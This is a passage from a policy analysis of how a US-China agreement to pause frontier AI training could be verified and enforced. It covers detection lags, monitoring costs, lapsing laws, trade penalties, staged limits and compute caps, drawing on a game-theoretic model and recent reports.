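After six months, the cheater does better by being caught than by showing restraint, so no amount of patience would make it comply. The pledge holds for lags of up to four months, or up to six if each secret month added only 0.1. People who disagree about whether a pause is enforceable may be disagreeing about how much a few months' lead is worth.

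The lag also includes the time governments take to act. If inspectors find a breach in one month and officials argue about it for five more, the pledge fails just as it would if inspectors had taken six months to find it. The dispute over compliance with the INF Treaty lasted five years.

Gan's paper adds that the time available gets shorter during a pause. The follower in the model would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. Chips keep accumulating, though, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.7, so a six-month lag that was safe at the beginning would be too long. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it started cheating on the first day.

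A shorter window requires more monitoring, and neither government would pay more for monitoring than it gained from the deal. With Gan's numbers, the deal stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. It lasts almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but only 11 if compute doubles every three months. That is a good reason to limit the growth of chips as well as training. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

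Gan's deal would also let most attempted breaches succeed at the start. Inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, because the cheater risks losing so much, so a breach would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what the governments would be willing to pay. A government that regarded one successful breach as a disaster wouldn't sign on those terms.

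### A law that lapses

Congress could write compute shares into law and let them lapse if a named official certified that China had broken a matching limit. The 1992 law on nuclear testing is a poor model because any country's test lifted the ban, nobody had to certify the test, and nothing restored the ban afterwards. An AI law could name a narrower trigger, such as a training run above a stated size. It could also loosen the limits in steps, for example by raising the research share from 5% to 15%, and restore the old limit after a year unless the official certified the breach again.

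A secret training run would be difficult to certify, so the law should also treat a refusal to admit inspectors for 30 days as a breach. Even so, an administration could certify a doubtful breach because it wanted to race, or ignore a real one because it wanted a trade deal. China would have trouble offering an equally credible law, because its leaders could probably change it at will, much as Russia's parliament undid its test-ban ratification within weeks.

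### Racing again, or withholding trade

Matched suspension is the simplest form of reciprocity. If one side trains beyond the limit, the other may do the same, ideally by the same amount and after giving notice, as the naval treaties of the 1930s required. But the matching response is also dangerous, and every other country shares the risk.

The threat may also not be credible. Gan ran the model with the scenario's risk estimates, under which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader then prefers to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower can work that out. The threat becomes credible after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. With the original monitoring cost, the deal works only from then until about month ten.

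Governments could withhold trade instead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. A trade penalty doesn't make AI more dangerous, and it can support a deal after signing. In the illustration with a six-month lag, a penalty that lowers the cheater's payoff by about 0.55 a month would be just enough to make the pledge hold. That is more than a fifth of what the cheater gets from restraint, and the penalty would have to last as long as the cheater's advantage.

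A US threat to restrict trade if China breaks an AI pledge may be less credible because China can restrict trade too. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the two countries escalated their trade and technology restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to remove them. The United States later refrained from imposing new controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. China might reasonably expect the same hesitation after an AI breach. A strong threat can also make the accompanying assurance harder to believe, as in Cebul and colleagues' survey experiment on Chinese demands, so China would want to know that the pressure would end once it complied.

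Chips are an even less certain lever. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licenses for some advanced AI chips case by case, and weeks later it put a 25% tariff on some advanced computing chips, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the licensed chips still weren't moving in September. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China didn't want the chips on offer. If so, withholding them would be a weak penalty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington also kept export controls out of the September talks on AI incidents. It therefore hasn't yet tried to trade those controls for restraint.

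### Reports first, limits later

Staging carries over best of these devices because the first steps need little trust and no new technology. The two governments could begin by reporting serious incidents and listing their largest data centers, and each could partly check the other's list by satellite. Next they could admit outside evaluators to the companies that run those sites, and only then limit training.

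*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests sharing information before holding trial inspections. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen racks of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory for much of the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Governments that disagree about inspectors can still start by monitoring what is visible from outside.

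The two sides could also stage the limits, stopping large training runs for one month, then two, then four. Even if nobody noticed a breach until a pause was over, the cheater's head start would be no longer than that pause, and the pledge in the illustration survives a four-month lag. As with the missile steps, each new pause should start only after inspectors have reported on the previous one.

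The early steps are weak evidence of good faith, since a government that meant to cheat would probably also share a list of data centers that satellites could find anyway. Talks could easily stall after those steps. A dated schedule for the later steps would at least make a stall obvious, and it would give companies time to build the monitoring equipment before anyone relied on it.

### Rewards and hostages

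Washington could also release benefits in instalments, as it did with Iran's frozen money, each time inspectors confirmed that China had gone several months without a prohibited training run. Lower tariffs would be a better reward than chips, because each shipment of chips would shorten the time China needed for a breakout.

Access to American chips in monitored data centers would also work as a reward, since Washington could cut it off. Baker and colleagues note that if governments could verify how exported chips are used, the United States could replace some of its sweeping export bans with narrower rules. The reward would then come with its own monitoring. China would probably worry that chips with verification features could be used to spy on it or could stop working in a crisis, so its engineers would need to inspect the design.

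Cash deposits carry over badly, because they would secure a limit on AI no better than they would secure a promise not to build a weapon. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project worries that chips would pile up like "dry tinder" during a long pause and allow explosive progress once it ended. It therefore proposes a much larger stake, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side places data centers where the other could destroy them.

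In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the AI 2040 plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia as if those countries had no say. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Vulnerable data centers lack this protection, so a false alarm could tempt either side to destroy or seize them first. This seems right, and a host government could also seize them for its own reasons. But Friedman accepts that large data centers, chip factories and power supplies are relatively easy to observe. Limiting how many chips each side adds would be a less dramatic way to prevent a dangerous buildup of computing power.

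### Unequal positions, lasting gains and private firms

A country that is behind may see any equal limit as a way to keep it there. In Gan's model, if the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from restraint, and the deal lasts 11 months instead of 19. At 60%, it lasts three months. But closing the gap doesn't solve the problem, because near equals have less time to respond to a breach. The best response is probably to offer the follower something other than AI progress, such as trade or shared safety research. Gan finds that if both sides verifiably do the same amount of safety research, the deal lasts about 25 months, because restraint becomes safer for both without increasing the gain from cheating.

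A follower might accept an unequal deal if it feared the alternative enough. Wagman's approach relies on this, since an agreement about when to brake doesn't have to settle who should lead. But the leader could stop braking as soon as its safeguards improved, even if the follower's hadn't. The agreement would need to specify whether both sides restart together.

The second objection is that nobody can make a country unlearn a method or be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START I perhaps the closest precedent for an AI deal. But nuclear arsenals change slowly, so the United States and Russia could let New START expire without immediately rushing to build more weapons. Under Gan's assumptions, after a two-year AI pause each country would have 16 times as much compute and could do research about four times as fast.

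That is a strong argument against a long pause if the only remedy for cheating is to end it. Short pauses, a cap on chips and triggers set well before the dangerous capability all reduce the loss. Safety knowledge also outlasts an agreement. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A pause that collapsed after a year could still leave both sides safer, unless one of them had spent the year getting far ahead.

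Governments would be promising how private companies will behave. A company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or a government might cheat and blame a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations, since a government should usually learn of a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If a government failed to report a large breach, the others could treat it as complicit. They would still need a milder response for ambiguous cases, such as asking for an explanation, then a closer inspection, then a temporary shutdown of the site.

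AI companies don't always oppose restraint. Goldstein and Salib note that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace this autumn. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could require a slowdown with essentially no further preparation, and would use auditors with extensive access inside the companies. The United States already stations full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The project warns that a government could abuse subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is another reason to use compute shares that apply equally to every developer.
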